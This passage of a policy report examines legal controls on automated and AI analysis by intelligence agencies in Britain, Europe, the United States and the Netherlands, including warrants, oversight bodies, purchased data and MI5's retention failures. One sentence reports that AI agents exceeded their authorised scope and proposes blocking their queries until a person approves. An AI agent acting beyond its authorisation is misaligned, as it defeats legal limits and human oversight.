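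That part of the ruling is a rare case in which British law expects public bodies to examine how well a tool performs, as well as have a person check its results. It rests on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, but Schedule 18 to that Act exempts MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from the duty. A police force that buys a face-matching program has to consider whether it works less well on some groups, while GCHQ could use the same program without that particular obligation.

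### Big Brother Watch and safeguards at every stage

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 led campaigners and journalists to challenge GCHQ's bulk interception, in which the agency collected large volumes of internet traffic and searched them for messages of interest. The Grand Chamber, the European Court's highest formation, gave its ruling in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It divided the process into stages:

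1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for an initial period.
2. Software filters them with selectors, which are search terms such as an email address.
3. Analysts examine what the filter has picked out.
4. The agency retains the results and uses them, which can include sharing them with other bodies.

The court held that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference grows from one stage to the next (5 Essex Chambers, *The Data Brief*, 2021). Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly serious interference. Storing it is more serious, even if only a computer can make sense of the material. Safeguards are most needed when information about a particular person is analysed or an analyst examines the content of messages.

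The court's scheme partly supports both sides of the argument about unseen processing. Interference begins before any person looks, so software alone can intrude. But the interference increases as the agency gets closer to an individual, so the method of processing matters. Modern tools fit the scheme awkwardly because a program might profile somebody's habits at the second stage, before an analyst has opened any messages. The court's reasoning suggests that strong safeguards should apply at that point, since the program is already analysing information about a particular person, but the court did not have to decide the question.

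Because the intrusion grows, the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, obtain independent authorisation at the start, and accept independent supervision and review afterwards. The court found three failings in the British system. Nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. Analysts could search with selectors linked to an individual, such as a man's personal email address, without prior approval inside the agency. The court also found that the system violated journalists' rights under Article 10 by giving too little protection to their confidential material (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*).

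The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) says the court now judges such systems by a "global assessment" of their safeguards as a whole, while critics would have preferred a fixed list of minimum standards. Strong supervision after the event could therefore make up for looser controls on searching, even though it cannot undo the intrusion.

*National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) goes further and argues that the court has stopped applying a structured proportionality test to mass surveillance. It says the court examines a state's procedures but no longer properly asks whether the surveillance justifies the intrusion on privacy, and that this has turned national security into an exception to Article 8. The three faults in the British system support part of this argument, because better paperwork and approvals could cure all of them. The paper also cites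 SURVEILLE, a European research project led by Scheinin, which in 2015 rated mass surveillance as extremely intrusive and at best moderately useful. That assessment predates most current machine learning, so it is weaker evidence about today's tools than about those in use then.

The same authors find some encouragement in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt its users' communications. They read it as recognising a core of privacy that no security interest can override. It is uncertain whether the court would apply this to a western European state, and whether automated analysis would ever intrude on that core. They count only one judgment from the court on facial recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which it expressly left open whether the technology can be justified in general.

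### Inspection exposes the people it protects

If human viewing adds to the intrusion, having a person check a machine's results reduces privacy. The pharmacy search described earlier flagged four of the five plotters, but it also wrongly flagged about 5,000 of 500,000 customers. An analyst has to check the flagged customers before the police visit them. This may spare the innocent ones a raid, but the analyst will read about their medicines and learn of their illnesses.

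To look for missed plotters, the agency could inspect a random 1 per cent of the customers the program had cleared. Analysts would then read about 4,950 more records, nearly doubling the number of people exposed, and the sample would have only a one in a hundred chance of including the plotter the program missed. Random checks may be worthwhile when mistakes are common, but they are a poor way to find one person among half a million.

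Lawyers who believe that machines intrude less than people do may also give agencies a reason to keep people out of the pipeline. An official could call a search less intrusive because no analyst sees the intermediate results, but then nobody could notice if the translation step failed. The public panel described earlier wanted both privacy and human oversight, which can conflict.

The right point for human review depends on what happens next. A person should check the results before an arrest, a border refusal or a new intrusion on a named individual, because a mistake then can do much more harm than a reviewer seeing the data. There is less reason for someone to read every message that a program is about to delete. The analyst can also see less data at first, for example only the suspicious purchase, and open the customer's full history if the purchase still looks suspicious.

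### The rules compared

The table sets out the main rules as of late 2026. "Human oversight" includes approval before collection, which is often the only form a rule requires.

| Rule | Status | Human oversight required? | Testing required? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8, as read in *Big Brother Watch* | In force | Yes, from authorisation to later review | No express duty | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights |
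| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | In force | Yes, mainly before collection | No express duty | Judicial Commissioners and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| UK 2024 amendment on low-privacy datasets | Introduced in stages | Yes, with less judicial approval | No express duty | The same bodies |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, Part 4 | In force, as amended in 2025 | Yes, for some decisions, with exemptions | No express duty | The data-protection regulator and courts, within limits |
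| EU AI Act | In force, but excludes national security | No, for excluded systems | No, for excluded systems | Nobody, for excluded systems |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Parties may leave out national security | No, where a party does so | No, where a party does so | Nobody, where a party does so |
| US memorandum and framework of October 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Formerly, for high-impact uses | Formerly, for high-impact uses | Nobody |
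| US memorandum of June 2026 | In force | In general terms | Yes | Agency heads and the White House |
| US analytic standards (Directive 203) | Not withdrawn by the 2026 memorandum | Yes, for finished analysis | No, for software | The intelligence agencies and their national director |

### Britain checks the warrant more closely than the software

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the interception system that the European court had examined. For a bulk interception warrant, a Secretary of State must decide that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. This "double lock" provides the independent authorisation that the earlier system lacked. The Act also requires agencies to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and to take particular care with sensitive material such as a journalist's confidential sources.

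Legal controls continue after collection. Under section 152, selecting intercepted material for examination must be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues infer that an agency must reassess this each time it selects material, whether a person or a program does the selecting. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it depends on what counts as examination. The equivalent safeguard in the older statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covered material that people read, looked at or listened to. If examination keeps that meaning, a program could sort and score messages for some time before section 152 applied.

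The 2016 Act does not expressly require agencies to measure how often a program is wrong, or to have a person confirm its findings. The Act's error-reporting system doesn't fill this gap, because section 231 defines an error as a failure to comply with a legal requirement. A search under an expired warrant is an error by this definition, but a program's wrongly flagging 5,000 pharmacy customers during a lawful search is not, if everyone followed the rules. The errors that agencies report to the Commissioner are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of their analysis.

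The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and his Judicial Commissioners can refuse a warrant, and his inspectors can demand documents and explanations. Refusal is a strong power because it can prevent an agency from getting the data a tool needs, but it works best before the agency has that data. If an agency buys a new program to use on material it already holds lawfully, there may be no new warrant to refuse. The Act also requires the Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel, which cannot forbid a tool but advises him and ministers on changing technology and on ways to use investigatory powers with less interference with privacy. In October 2021 the panel published a paper on how to measure intrusion.

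People who believe an agency has acted unlawfully against them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that can hear secret evidence. It can quash a warrant, order an agency to destroy records and award compensation. But people whom a program has wrongly flagged will seldom know they have anything to complain about.

### Datasets with a low expectation of privacy

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 relaxed the rules for some bulk datasets. Under the 2016 Act, an agency needed a warrant from a minister and the approval of a Judicial Commissioner to keep a bulk personal dataset, even if anyone could download it. The amendment added Part 7A, which sets a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. An agency must consider the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made it public or consented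 to its use, whether a publisher exercised editorial control, how widely known the data is and whether others have already used it.

A collection of newspaper articles would probably qualify, but a leaked set of medical records should not. Cases in between are harder, such as a photograph that a woman posted on a public page for her cousins, without expecting an intelligence agency to use it to train a face-matching program. The British survey found that some people object to agencies processing even public posts.

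Under Part 7A, the head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can authorise the agency to keep a dataset. A Judicial Commissioner approves the category it belongs to, and the agency can then add datasets to that category without returning to a judge. This saves work on harmless material, but the judge may see only a description of the type of data. Officials make the harder decision about whether a particular dataset fits the category. They also have to notice when several harmless datasets become revealing in combination, which a judge who approves categories one by one may not see.

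The 2024 Act also introduced warrants for examining bulk datasets that stay on another organisation's computers. An agency can no longer avoid the rules by searching the data there without copying it. Ministers have brought the Act into force in stages, so the rules that apply to a dataset depend on when the agency obtained or used it. Neither change adds a duty to test the software that will analyse the data.

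### When a person must take the decision

Part 4 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 applies only to the intelligence services. Section 96 forbids them to rely entirely on automated processing for a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises the decision, the person consents, or the decision relates to a contract with that person. When the law requires or authorises such an automated decision, section 97 obliges the agency to tell the person, who can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that involves a human.

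These sections apply only to decisions, so they do not cover most analysis. A program that only ranks people for an analyst to read about has probably not made a decision within the meaning of section 96.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the definition so that, for the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under the equivalent rules for companies and the police, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". An officer who approves each match after a few seconds has had an opportunity to reject it, so an intelligence agency could argue that section 96 doesn't apply. A police force would find it harder to argue that the same officer's involvement was meaningful.

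Section 110 weakens the protection further by exempting an agency from these rights, and from several of the regulator's enforcement powers, where safeguarding national security requires it. Some exemption is unavoidable, because telling a suspected spy about an automated decision would reveal that the agency was watching him. But the exemption should apply only where it is needed, and an agency that has to keep a decision secret from a suspect can usually still have an officer review it.

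### What the European rules leave out

Once the relevant duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to test them and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It also addresses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government body or a private company operates them.

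The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an intelligence service passes a face-matching system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. The same software could therefore be subject to detailed rules when the police use it but exempt from them when the intelligence service does. A supplier that sells only to intelligence agencies also has no duty under the Act to produce the test records that a police customer could expect.

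The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. Article 3 lets a party exclude activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they remain consistent with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions. Ratification therefore makes little difference to an intelligence agency, because its country need not apply the convention to the agency's work.

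Neither text removes the duties in the older European Convention on Human Rights, so *Big Brother Watch* remains the more important source for intelligence work in Europe. EU courts may add less protection than they once did. Duroy and Scheinin report that the EU's Court of Justice has begun to accept, on national security grounds, bulk collection and retention that it previously considered impermissible.

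### The United States replaces its AI rules

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, together with a framework for governing AI in national security work. The framework prohibited some uses and set minimum practices for those it classed as high-impact. Agencies had to assess the risks, test a system under realistic conditions, train its operators and provide human oversight, with attention to automation bias. Officials could waive some practices, and no outside body could compel an agency to follow them.

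One rule prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that would let readers recognise this. The rule was still formally in place in April 2026, when the CIA's deputy director described the agency's first AI-generated report. It is not publicly known whether that report carried a warning or needed one.

President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims for agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial systems, make sure they work and remain accountable for their use. Agencies must test, evaluate, validate and verify AI systems. Systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. Agency heads remain responsible for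 compliance with the Constitution and privacy law.

The memorandum sets real requirements, but does not itself specify when a person must review a result, what error rate is acceptable or which uses need extra care. An agency could meet the memorandum's definition of controllability by monitoring a system's overall performance, without anyone examining a conclusion about a particular person. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects operations if a supplier suddenly changes its mind, but it also prevents the supplier from stopping misuse of its product in this way.

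Much depends on the detailed rules. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by early September, and standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October. The policy is supposed to follow the government's civilian AI rules as far as appropriate, which include testing and human oversight for high-impact uses. There is little public sign of either document, but some of the guidance may be classified, so officials may have met the deadlines.

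Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026) sees the memorandum as one of two directives that mark a more cautious approach after the administration's early enthusiasm for deregulation. Klare's view is reasonable if the comparison is with having no national security rules on AI, but the memorandum contains fewer specific protections than the framework it replaced for people whom a system wrongly identifies.

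The intelligence agencies also have their own directives. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for finished analysis, whatever tools the analyst used. It requires reports to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, and to explain uncertainty. A report drafted by AI should meet those standards too, so readers still have some protection despite the loss of the 2024 warning rule. But the directive does not specify how to test the program that produced the report. Directive 505, issued in January 2025, deals with AI itself. The June 2026 memorandum does not mention it by name, so it is unclear whether the memorandum rescinds it. If the directive survives, agencies must revise it to match the new policy.

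Outsiders cannot enforce the memorandum in court. Its final section creates no legal right against the government, as is usual in presidential memoranda. Someone harmed by an agency's use of AI would first have to find out that AI was involved, then rely on the Constitution or a statute. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can investigate, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court supervises some kinds of collection, but none of them specializes in regulating analytic software.

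### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was the closest thing the United States had to an independent body that could examine such programs and publish its findings. The district court's *Memorandum Opinion* in the case about its members describes the Board's task as analysing and reporting on the government's counterterrorism actions, so that officials give proper weight to privacy and civil liberties. The Record reports that the Board has five seats and that members of both parties serve six-year terms.

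In early 2025 President Trump removed the Board's Democratic members and left one Republican, Beth Williams. With one member, the Board could not open or close projects, but its staff could continue work that members had already approved. In April 2026 the staff issued a report that largely praised Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Civil-liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff may have done careful work, but readers could not tell whether Democratic members would have disagreed.

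Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district court ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide the case of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission. The Court's final decision in 2026 expanded the president's power to remove officials, with few exceptions, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

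That decision makes the Board members' case harder, but the appeals court still heard it in November 2026. Their lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted the Board to be independent when it moved the Board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its founding statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). A victory could restore the quorum and let the Board begin new reviews, including of AI. Even then, the Board could only investigate, report and advise, and an agency that disagreed with its findings could keep using the tool.

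## How can automation skip the legal and ethical steps that come before collection?

Most safeguards in surveillance law apply before an agency obtains any data. Automation can bypass them without anyone intending it. An analyst may use a search tool without knowing which sources it covers, or software may begin a new search based on the results of the last one. An agency can also buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, or reuse data it collected for another purpose.

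### The same inquiry by hand and by machine

Suppose an officer wants to know whether an anonymous social media account belongs to a man under investigation. Working by hand, she writes down her purpose and looks at the account's public page. If a photograph of his car answers her question, she stops. Otherwise she may search for his telephone number, and then consider applying for records from the company that runs the site. Each new source takes effort, so she has a reason to ask whether she needs it.

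With an automated tool, she types the man's name into a single search box. Seconds later she sees the public page, an email address from a hacked database, posts from a forum he left ten years ago, and a map of where his phone has been. The photograph of the car would still have answered her question, but she now knows much more about him than she set out to learn.

| Judgement before collection | Officer working by hand | One query to many sources | Result that starts the next collection |
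|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the agency need this data? | She has a purpose for each source | One purpose covers every source | The original purpose carries over, even if it no longer fits |
| Would something less intrusive do? | She tries the mildest source first | Lost, because mild and intrusive sources open together | Lost, because the software follows the lead without comparing alternatives |
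| Does the intrusion need permission? | She knows what she is about to open and can apply first | She must decide before she knows what will come back | Lost, unless the software stops and waits for a person |
| Should collection continue? | She can stop after each source | She can stop only after everything has arrived | Lost, if nobody reads the results in between |

The manual sequence is an ideal, and an officer with a web browser can also move from page to page without asking whether she should. But the work involved limits how many pages she can visit in an afternoon. An automated tool removes that limit, so the agency has to set one deliberately, ideally before anyone uses the tool.

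### Dutch tools with unknown sources

The Dutch intelligence services did not make that decision properly, according to CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2021). CTIVD is the committee that reviews the civilian service, AIVD, and the military service, MIVD. Its report, which ministers sent to parliament in February 2022, concerns open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from publicly accessible sources. Some agencies also count data that anyone can buy as OSINT.

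CTIVD examined the period from mid-2020 to the end of March 2021. It interviewed staff, read internal policies and studied commercial products to assess whether the services understood their tools well enough before using them. It did not review how officers had used the tools in particular cases.

A single search with these tools could query hundreds of sources at once and display the results as a map or a network of contacts. Some sources were innocuous, such as news articles, but the tools could also contain phone locations and data leaked from social media services. Vendors sometimes merge these sources into one searchable dataset with billions of data points, and they may be reluctant to explain where the data came from. An agency that builds its own tool knows what data it contains, but needs the money and specialists to build it.

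Dutch law offered two main legal bases for these searches. Article 25 of the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 gives the services a general power to consult public sources without authorisation. Article 38 covers "systematic" collection about a person, which requires authorisation. A search is systematic if the service can reasonably foresee that it will produce a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of someone's private life. The officer therefore has to predict what a search will return, which is hard without knowing the tool's sources.

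AIVD had largely avoided this difficulty through a policy that a single query of a target's name was never systematic. The rule makes sense for a telephone directory, where one query returns one number. When one query searches hundreds of sources, the number of queries no longer indicates how much the officer will learn. CTIVD pointed out that a "simple check" could return enough varied data to need authorisation. MIVD had its own exception for "business information" about fighters, meaning their methods, activities and business contacts. CTIVD found that this exception had no basis in law, and MIVD removed it during the review.

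MIVD used Article 38 with an automated tool 73 times in the period, and AIVD used it once. CTIVD attributes the difference mainly to how often the services used the tools, since MIVD used them routinely and AIVD was still testing them. But AIVD's count may also be lower because its policy led it to class some searches as non-systematic. Only a review of individual searches could show how many needed authorisation and did not get it.

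Such a review would also have been difficult because the services did not always record Article 25 searches that found nothing. Someone could search for the same woman forty times and leave a record of only the few searches that succeeded. CTIVD concluded that it could not supervise the boundary between the two articles.

### What the services should have checked first

Before buying a tool, the services considered what it would add to their work and whether using it might expose their staff or reveal whom they were investigating. CTIVD was satisfied with their attention to secrecy. But the services had not decided beforehand whether the intrusion was proportionate, and had not adequately assessed how reliable the data was. They also had no established criteria for judging a product before acquiring it.

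CTIVD wanted the intelligence services to find out how each tool worked and, as far as possible, which sources it used. They could then have switched off a function, restricted the tool to trained staff or told officers not to copy certain results. Knowing the sources also matters ethically. Since March 2019, trading in stolen data has been a crime in the Netherlands, and CTIVD took this as a sign of how Dutch society regards the copying of leaked records. An officer who does not know that a result came from a hacked database cannot consider whether the case is serious enough to justify using it.

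The services' staff checked results afterwards. They compared doubtful findings with another source, and no one took action against a person solely because of a query. CTIVD found that this respected the Dutch ban on automated decisions. But the checks did not make up for the missing assessment, because an officer has already seen a result by the time she decides that it is irrelevant or too intrusive.

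CTIVD recommended that parliament provide a clearer legal basis, with safeguards for both the tools and their sources, because lawmakers had not foreseen such searches when they wrote the 2017 Act. It also recommended that the services aim for lawful data processing when selecting a tool, preferably under a joint policy.

### The ministers' reply and the follow-up

In their letter to parliament, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2022), the Dutch ministers accepted all the recommendations. They promised to consider the legal basis in a planned revision of the Act. They had also noticed that Article 38 protected people when an officer systematically searched public sources, but not commercial ones. Until parliament changed the law, the services would voluntarily apply the same safeguards to both.

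The letter also emphasised that CTIVD had found no unlawful conduct and only one instance of carelessness. This offers limited reassurance, because CTIVD had not examined individual uses. In its report, CTIVD considered unlawful conduct highly likely because the services had given the rules too little thought before and while buying their tools.

The services began a pilot in November 2022 to work out how to assess their tools. Nearly a year later, CTIVD's *Uitkomsten pilot afweging tools OSINT* (2023) reported that staff were more aware of the risks and that the services had agreed on a framework for judging them. They had taken measures to reduce the risks of some tools, but not all. CTIVD gave them twelve weeks to compile a complete list of their tools and apply the framework to each. The services still needed to compile this list nearly two years after the original report, which suggests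 that tools can easily enter an agency without central control.

Ministers De Jonge and Ollongren (2023) replied within two weeks, in *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD*. They agreed that the services should address the risks of all their tools, including those outside OSINT, but did not commit to the twelve weeks. They said the services would discuss priorities, phases and a feasible deadline with CTIVD.

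The law has been slower to change. In June 2026, Dutch law still had no specific basis for acquiring commercial datasets, according to *Data bought, rights ignored*, a study by Ruckerbauer and Wetzling (2026) for the European think tank interface. Ministers expected to send parliament a draft of the revised Act later that year. Even where Article 38 applies, a minister can leave the authorisation to the head of the service, who can delegate it to a subordinate, and no independent body has to agree. The procedure still requires an officer to give written reasons, but it is much weaker than the British double lock described earlier.

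### Analysis that starts new collection

The feedback loop described earlier, in which the results of one search lead to the next, can run without a person approving each step. Little public evidence shows how often intelligence agencies allow this, so the danger is mostly inferred from what the tools can do.

Many OSINT tools already map relationships between people. If one also searched for everyone it found, and each person had 20 contacts with no overlap, it would go from one suspect to 20 more people after one step and another 400 after two. The software would have collected data on 420 people besides the suspect, although the officer had considered the intrusion on the suspect alone. An authorisation under Article 38 can cover several people, but only a limited and specified number, so it would be difficult to argue that it covered people whose names nobody knew when the officer applied.

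The problem is harder when the software also decides where to look. AI companies disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, had exceeded their authorised scope. An agency that let such a program choose its sources could not rely on a written instruction to stay within a warrant. It would have to deny the program access to anything the warrant doesn't cover, for example with software that blocks a query until someone approves it.

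### Data bought instead of obtained under a warrant

Buying data can remove the authorisation step even if a person makes every decision. Advertising-based intelligence (ADINT) is the best-known example. When someone opens a free app, an automated auction may decide which advertisement appears. The app sends bidders information about the phone, which can include the phone's location and advertising identifier. Companies collect these records, and data brokers combine and resell them. A vendor of search tools can then buy the data and offer it to intelligence agencies.

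The records often reveal a person's identity even when they don't contain a name. A phone that spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at another probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. Journalists at Netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker and could use them to trace the movements of intelligence and military staff.

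An American participant in the interface study explained how agencies can get round a legal control by buying data. In the United States, a communications company may give location data directly to the government only with a court order, but the law does not stop it from selling the data to another company, such as a broker, which can then sell it to the government. The agency gets data that it would have needed a judge's permission to demand, so the rule does not protect the phone's owner.

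The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has shown that an agency can restore a missing legal step. Christopher Wray, then its director, testified in 2023 that the bureau had bought location data derived from internet advertising for a national security pilot project. He said the bureau had since stopped and now obtained such data through a court-authorised process. His testimony does not establish how much the change hindered investigators, but it weakens the argument that nobody could use this data under a court's supervision.

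European agencies have bought data too, although the public evidence varies in strength. Ruckerbauer and Wetzling collected these examples:

- In Hungary, the news site VSquare and the research group Citizen Lab reported in April 2026 that at least three intelligence services had used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. The study calls this the first proof of systematic use by security agencies in an EU country.
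- In Norway, the oversight committee found that the intelligence service was buying metadata from companies without a clear legal basis, and concluded that this was unlawful. The defence ministry now applies the same procedures to these purchases as to openly available information.
- In Austria, the interior ministry bought Tangles, the platform to which Webloc belongs, but would not confirm whether it uses the location function.
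- In France, the foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law that would let it buy internet browsing data. Parliament has not passed one. The study suspects that the service may have tried other ways of getting the data, but this is speculation.

An agency may process personal data even before it signs a contract, because vendors offer samples and trial subscriptions. One overseer in the study said that testing new technology with companies was a major source of concern. AIVD, for example, used a tool twice in real operations while officially still testing it.

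Buying access to data without copying it can leave another gap. Britain has a new warrant for examining bulk datasets on other organisations' computers. Under the government's code of practice, the warrant does not apply if the organisation's own employee examines the data and reports back to the agency. Ruckerbauer and Wetzling consider this a potential loophole. Unless another rule applied, an officer could avoid needing a warrant for a search by paying the organisation to run it.

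An agency's legal label for a dataset can also affect how long the agency keeps the data. In a later review, CTIVD found that MIVD had registered some bulk datasets under its general power to use informants, although an MIVD online agent had obtained them under a more strictly controlled power. The wrong label gave MIVD a longer retention period, which CTIVD judged unlawful. MIVD took measures after CTIVD raised the matter.

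### Data reused to train or run another tool

An agency can intrude further on people's privacy without collecting anything new, as in the earlier example of a program that infers illnesses from pharmacy records. Training a program raises the same problem. Engineers might take phone locations the agency bought for one investigation and use them to train a program that works out where people live, worship and seek medical treatment. Because the agency already holds the data, no one may ask the legal and ethical questions that come before collection.

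David Anderson, a lawyer, reviewed Britain's Investigatory Powers Act for the government in 2023. He set out the agencies' view that they use the structure of a whole dataset to train models and do not search it for individuals of interest. Like the argument from some practitioners described earlier, this view leaves out the finished tool, which can affect people whose records were never in the dataset.

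The British overseer, IPCO, has resisted treating training a model as harmless by definition. In a passage from its 2024 annual report that Ruckerbauer and Wetzling quote, IPCO accepted that the intended use of data is relevant to how much privacy people can expect. But it said that using data to develop a model does not necessarily imply a low expectation of privacy, and that the model's purpose might suggest the opposite.

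Deleting the location records does not fully solve this problem, because an agency may erase them on time and keep using the program it trained on them. The original authorisation therefore needs to cover training explicitly, or the agency needs to reconsider its reasons when someone proposes using the records for training.

### How far the gap persists

Ruckerbauer and Wetzling questioned the people who oversee intelligence agencies to find out whether anyone outside the agencies could catch these omissions. In May 2025, they brought together representatives of twelve oversight bodies from nine European countries, Canada and the United States at the Council of Europe. Ten delegations had sent written answers beforehand, though not all of them answered every question.

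| Question about commercially sourced data | What delegations reported |
|---|---|
| Does the law explicitly restrict the types of data or vendors? | Six said no |
| Does an independent body help to authorise purchases? | Yes in two countries |
| Must the agency inform the overseer of a new contract? | All but one said no |
| Can the overseer block a contract? | None claimed a binding power |
| Does the overseer know what data agencies send to companies for processing? | Two said yes, six said no |
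| Must agencies reassess proportionality after major changes to a dataset? | Five said yes, four said no |
| Can the overseer see logs of how agencies processed the data? | Nine said yes, and one could request copies |
| Can the overseer order the agency to delete a dataset? | Two said yes |

Overseers could inspect past activity much more easily than they could influence future activity. Nearly all could obtain logs, but almost none would hear about a purchase in time to question it. Access to logs is also less useful than it appears. One delegation had no tool to analyse them, and another had a tool from an agency but considered it inadequate.

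The number of countries found to require independent authorisation depended on how the question was worded. In the written answers, half the countries said they required prior authorisation for at least some purchases. The researchers then realised that this could include approval by a manager inside the agency. When they asked at the workshop about approval from outside the executive, only two countries said they required it.

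The researchers promised anonymity, so nobody can match the answers to countries or check them against national law. The participants spoke as individuals, not for their institutions. They came from countries with relatively developed oversight, so the situation elsewhere may well be worse. The survey measures what overseers can do, not how often agencies buy data, which most participants could not have disclosed anyway.

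Some participants did not want more power over purchases. One thought that reviewing contracts might slow the services down, and others lacked the staff to read minor ones. Other participants replied that contracts help them work out what an agency is doing and where to look next. An overseer could limit the workload by reviewing only contracts that involve sensitive or bulk data, as long as the agency told it about all of them.

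### The case for lighter rules

Agencies have reasonable arguments for treating public and commercial data less strictly than intercepted messages. The Dutch ministers argued in their 2022 letter that OSINT intrudes relatively little on privacy. The services must use the least intrusive method that works, so they should turn to open sources before hacking a phone or intercepting calls. If every newspaper search needed a warrant, officers would have less reason to try open sources first.

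The ministers' argument is convincing for newspapers but much less so for a tool that returns months of someone's movements, which may well intrude more than intercepting a single call. The argument depends on how much an officer learns, but the legal category is based on where the data came from. The ministers implicitly recognised this when they decided to apply the stricter safeguards to commercial sources.

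The ministers also argued that automated OSINT can protect people from mistakes, because officers can check one source against another. CTIVD agreed that this was an advantage. But the check is useful only to the extent that the sources are independent. If two brokers have bought the same leaked database and it contains a wrong address, both will repeat it, and the match will make an officer more confident that the address is right. The officer needs to know where the data came from to tell whether the sources are independent.

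A participant in the interface study also reported hearing agencies argue that strict rules would put a democracy's agencies at a disadvantage, because hostile states can buy the same data. This is a good argument against banning purchases, but a requirement to explain and authorise them would still let an agency buy what it needs. A woman's location history is also no less private because a foreign spy can buy it. Her own government may have more power over her than the spy, since it can arrest her, refuse her a security clearance or stop her at the border.

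The agencies' best argument for exempting commercially available data is the burden of paperwork. Anderson recommended a lighter British procedure for harmless public datasets because he considered the full one disproportionately burdensome. His reasoning supports lighter rules for data that reveals little, however an agency obtained it, but not an exemption for all data that is for sale.

The Netherlands, like Britain, has moved some way towards sorting data by its contents. Under a temporary regulation from 2020, the Dutch services assign each bulk dataset to one of three levels of access, depending partly on how much it reveals about people's private lives. Ministers have accepted, at least in part, most of the recommendations in a later CTIVD review of bulk datasets, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).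 The access levels determine who may use a dataset after a service has acquired it, so they do not replace a decision about whether to acquire it.

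## What happened when agencies had rules that their systems did not enforce?

Surveillance law limits how long an agency may keep data, who may search it and why. Staff can stay within those limits only if the agency's computers delete old files, block people without permission and record what everyone does. MI5, the FBI and the Dutch intelligence services all had written rules that their systems did not apply, and all broke them as a result.

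### MI5 kept data that it should have deleted

British law requires an agency to destroy every copy of intercepted material as soon as it has no more grounds to keep it. The agency must also limit the number of copies, and of people who can see them, to the minimum it needs. A code of practice from January 2016 set maximum retention periods for bulk interception, normally no more than two years, and told agencies to delete the data automatically at the end of each period where possible. MI5 also had internal policies, and in 2013 it told all staff to judge whether keeping information was still legally justified.

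The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a case brought by two campaign groups, exposed MI5's failure to follow these rules. It mainly concerns a "technology environment" in which MI5 stored and analysed data from interception and other surveillance. MI5 gave this environment interim approval in October 2010, although there were no policies on how staff should use and manage it. An internal minute from November 2014 recorded that MI5 did not apply its retention policy to much of its data and kept a vast amount that it did not need. Later papers described "ungoverned spaces" and compared much of the environment to the "wild west".

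A Home Office briefing from December 2013 suggests how this happened. Since the London bombings of 2005, MI5 had designed its computer systems mainly to avoid missing intelligence, and legal compliance had not kept pace. Deleting data can seem dangerous to an agency that fears missing a plot, so the agency can easily postpone building deletion software.

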